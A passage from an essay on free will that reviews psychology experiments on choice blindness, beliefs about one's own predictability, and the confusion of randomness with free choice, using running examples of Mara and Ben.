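Explanations like those of the Los Angeles students are useful only if people know why they chose as they did. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to test this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the pictures face down, slid one across and asked the participant to explain the choice. Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs, and in three of them the experimenter used a second card hidden behind the first to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

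Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. They noticed no more than 27% even when they had unlimited time to choose and the two faces looked quite different. When the researchers also counted everyone who mentioned something odd in the interview afterwards, the total rose to at most 26% of all swaps.

Most participants explained why they preferred the face they had turned down. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations of real choices and swapped ones. Some explanations fit only the swapped face, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the dark hair of the woman in the swapped photo. Others fit only the original, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her for her smile.

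Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. They later tested for it by having people taste two jams or smell two teas, then secretly switching the containers. People detected no more than a third of the switches, and missed some even between flavors as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. If Ben tried this on Mara, she might well drink the tea she hadn't chosen and tell him why she liked it.

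The result is most damaging to accounts like Compton's, in which the actor's own awareness reveals what settled the choice. Seconds after choosing, participants gave detailed explanations for something they had not chosen, so the reasons they gave cannot have caused the choice. These explanations sounded just like the ones given when nothing had been swapped, so even in those cases, confidence and detail are not good evidence that an explanation is true.

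Something in the participants may still have settled their original choices. Someone may have picked the blonde woman because of her hair, then lost track of that reason when the other picture arrived. People may also sometimes know their reasons. In the charity experiment, participants' earlier ratings predicted most of the choices that mattered. A reason stated beforehand that predicts what someone does is much better evidence than one given afterwards. The face task also gave people little reason to care which picture they received.

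Participants may have seen the swap and been too polite to mention it. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that the interviews afterwards ruled this out, but later work makes that less clear. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014), about 10% of 87 adolescents reported a swap when it happened, but more than half said later that they had noticed one. Some may have noticed and kept quiet, and others may have convinced themselves afterwards that they had noticed.

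Another possibility is that people forget what they chose. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014) counts against this, because people who had missed a swap could often recall their original choice fairly accurately. People may also register a swap without being able to report it. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), people were less confident in political answers that researchers had altered than in their real ones, even when they had not detected the change. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) adds evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people register swaps they do not report.

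If these replies are right, the original choice leaves more of a trace than the first experiment suggested. But a widening pupil is part of a person's physical state, not their awareness. It could help a scientist work out what someone really chose even as that person sincerely explains why they chose the opposite.

### Whether choosing feels settled or open

People tend to report that their own choices are less settled than other people's, which is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if choices looked random from outside and determined from inside. Pronin and Kugler (2010), in *People believe they have more free will than others*, found that students rated their own past and future as harder to predict in advance than a roommate's. In two further experiments, participants saw more possible paths in their own futures than in their peers', whether the paths were good or bad. In a fourth,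 participants thought that intentions and desires would drive their own behaviour more than other people's, and that personality and history would matter less.

The last result partly supports the claim, since people do think that something of their own guides what they do, though they don't experience it as ruling out the alternatives. In Inside Science's *Everyone Thinks Everyone Else Has Less Free Will* (2010), Pronin attributes the difference to people judging themselves from inside and others from outside. Mara knows she nearly had coffee this morning, while Ben sees only that she had tea again.

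The effect is smaller than it first appeared. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* (Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first experiment three times, with questions about choices such as university, career and marriage. In the original, ratings of self and other differed by 1.08 standard deviations. In the replications, the difference was 0.84 among 47 students in Hong Kong, 0.30 among 126 American students online, and 0.33 among 424 more. Each person in these experiments rated either themselves or someone else. When another 434 people rated both, the averages were identical, at 3.44 on a seven-point scale. People may see themselves as unpredictable mainly because they aren't thinking of anyone else, and correct this once they make the comparison.

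Chandrashekar and colleagues also doubt that the question measures belief in free will. A person may call her future unpredictable only because she finds it hard to predict, and a rating scale cannot show whether she also means that it is undetermined.

Ebert and Wegner (2011), in *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, show that people confuse randomness with free choice. They had 249 people press P or Q a hundred times, following instructions on a screen. For some the letters alternated, and for others the computer chose each letter at random. Nobody had any choice in either case, but those who followed the random instructions rated their freedom of choice higher, at 3.81 on a five-point scale against 3.41 for the others. People who did not believe in free will showed the effect as much as those who did.

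In a second experiment, 299 people watched a triangle move around a screen and imagined it was an alien. Some triangles repeated a sequence of nine movements seven times, while others made the same movements in a new random order each time. Viewers rated the random triangles higher for free choice (3.36 against 2.76) and judged them more thoughtful. The difference persisted among 103 other viewers who could see from the start the path the triangle would have to follow.

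Ebert and Wegner add that the effects are modest, and that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an action to seem free. The results still weaken any argument based on how free people seem to us. The viewers saw a will behind movement that came only from a computer's random number generator. If Mara's unpredictable mornings give Ben a strong sense that she is choosing freely, he would probably have the same sense if a biased coin in her brain produced them.

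Other researchers have asked more directly what choosing feels like. In 2004 the philosopher Eddy Nahmias and his colleagues asked students what they meant when they said, after a hard decision, that they could have chosen otherwise. About six in ten meant that they would have done so if something had been different, such as other considerations coming to mind. About a third meant that they could have done so with everything exactly the same, which Hadley claimed ordinary people never mean. In 2013 Oisín Deery and colleagues explained determinism to participants before asking them about a decision. The participants tended to agree that, if determinism were true, something about how the decision had felt would be mistaken. The two studies point to different conclusions, probably in large part because their questions were worded differently.

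The feeling of freedom may not depend on whether a choice is open. In 2015 Stephan Lau, Anette Hiemisch and Roy Baumeister reported six experiments in which people felt freer when a decision was easy and led to something good. Neither conflict between reasons nor greater effort made them feel freer. These results count against the idea that people feel most free when they are torn, like the woman in Kane's example. They fit List's example, in which his friends always know what he will drink.

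Surveys of belief help even less with the underlying question. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping* reports that belief in free will and belief in determinism are often uncorrelated. Many people apparently hold both, or neither, without seeing them as rivals. A compatibilist might take this as a sign that common sense favors compatibilism, and a critic might say that the respondents had never thought about it. Even if they all agreed, that would be evidence about the concept of free will, not about what happens in Mara's brain.

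Even if everyone felt that their choices were open, this would not show that the choices are open, because according to the argument attributed to Planck, people would feel the same way in a deterministic world. To learn from the feeling, researchers would have to find that choosing felt different to people whose choices were determined and people whose choices were not, and nobody knows how to identify either group.
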